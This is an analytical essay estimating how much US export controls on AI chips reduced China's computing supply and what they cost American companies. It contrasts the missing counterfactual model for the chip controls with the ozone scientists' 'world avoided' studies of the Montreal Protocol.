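If China had been free to buy any chip, it might now have Nvidia chips equivalent to roughly 1.8 to 3 million H100s. This estimate assumes that China would have received 15% to 25% of Nvidia's chips, which make up about 12 million (60%) of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China were about 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal.

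Chinese companies got about 900,000 H100 equivalents from Nvidia by legal purchase or smuggling, at most half as many as they might have got without the controls. They also rented about a million abroad, for a total of 1.9 million. On these figures, the controls may have reduced China's supply by anything from almost nothing to 1.1 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The controls raised costs and pushed Chinese companies to use chips in other countries, but the loopholes may have offset much of the direct loss.

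The difference in investment between the two countries further complicates the estimate. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out Chinese state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. Still, American spending rose so fast that China's share of the world's chips would probably have fallen even without controls.

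Rhodium Group projects the effects of two policies. Under one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under the other, it enforces strict limits on renting and smuggling and stops H200 sales. The table shows computing power installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
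|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference if Chinese factories struggle and a much smaller one if they do well. People who credit the controls usually assume that China cannot replace foreign chips soon. That assumption looks sound for 2026 and 2027, because memory is limiting Huawei's output, but it is much less certain for 2030.

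Writers who see little effect tend to measure something else. *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China*, written by a market-research firm and published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, cites the number of Chinese companies bringing new chips to market. This would show that the controls had backfired only if those companies would not have existed without the controls and their chips made up for the missing imports. The small gap in test scores that Stanford reports has a similar weakness, because without the controls Chinese models might have been ahead by now, or the gap might have been the same.

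Others think the controls changed what Chinese developers work on. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, says computing power is scarce in China and companies have responded with their own innovations. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency, everyday adoption and robots partly because they lack chips and capital, and partly because of Beijing's own priorities.

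Economists usually handle this kind of problem by comparing similar groups, only one of which faced the policy. Liu and colleagues used this method on the 2007 export rule, but they measured Chinese research and patents, which don't show whether the American lead grew. The remote-access rule offers a better opportunity. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that relied on rented chips before November 2026 with those that owned most of theirs, and see whose models fell further behind. But the crackdown on distillation began at about the same time and may have hurt some developers more than others.

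### The cost to American companies

The controls have cost American companies sales, but rarely as much as they first feared. After the H20 ban of April 2025, Nvidia said it would lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. Fifteen percent of Nvidia's sales is a large sum, but the company could sell much of its output to other customers because chips were scarce.

Toolmakers have fewer alternative customers. Applied Materials expected the affiliates rule to reduce its sales by $600 million over a year, or about 2%, before the two governments suspended the rule.

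The broadest estimate, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is $130 billion in lost market value. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues there tracked the share prices of American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than expected from market movements, an average loss of $857 million per company. Their revenue and employment also fell, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones elsewhere. The study covers many kinds of goods, and most of its cases predate the AI boom, so it is a poor guide to Nvidia's losses.

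Weaker sales could eventually leave American companies with less to spend on research, although CSIS found no substantial harm to innovation so far. American AI developers gain because chips are easier to get when Chinese companies can't bid for them.

The US government has not published an estimate that compares these costs with the benefits of the chip controls. The Environmental Protection Agency published such an estimate for the ozone treaty, for which it could count deaths from skin cancer, an agreed harm.

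### The test that ozone scientists had

Ozone scientists judge the treaty with "world avoided" studies, which run the same computer model of the atmosphere twice, once with actual emissions and once assuming that CFC use kept growing. Scientists can check the first run against measurements from balloons, satellites and ground stations. If it matches them, they have good reason to trust the chemistry in the second run.

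Paul Newman and colleagues published the best-known study of a world without the Montreal Protocol in 2009. Like the treaty's scientific panel, they assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and colleagues used the weather of recent years to estimate what the treaty had already achieved. They found that without it, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

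The 3% growth rate in these studies is an assumption about what companies and governments would have done without the treaty, and some countries might have restricted CFCs on their own as the damage grew. But scientists can rerun the model with a different growth rate, and they agree on what to measure.

The chip controls lack both an agreed measure and a tested model of how chips turn into national power. However, the Institute for Progress published a forecast a month before the remote-access rule. As 정 reports it, China would have had 8.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 if earlier trends had continued, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the rule ended all of that renting and nothing replaced it, the total would be about 6 million. Analysts might still struggle to detect this fall of about a third, because the bottom of ChinaTalk's 90% range is already about a third below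 its median.
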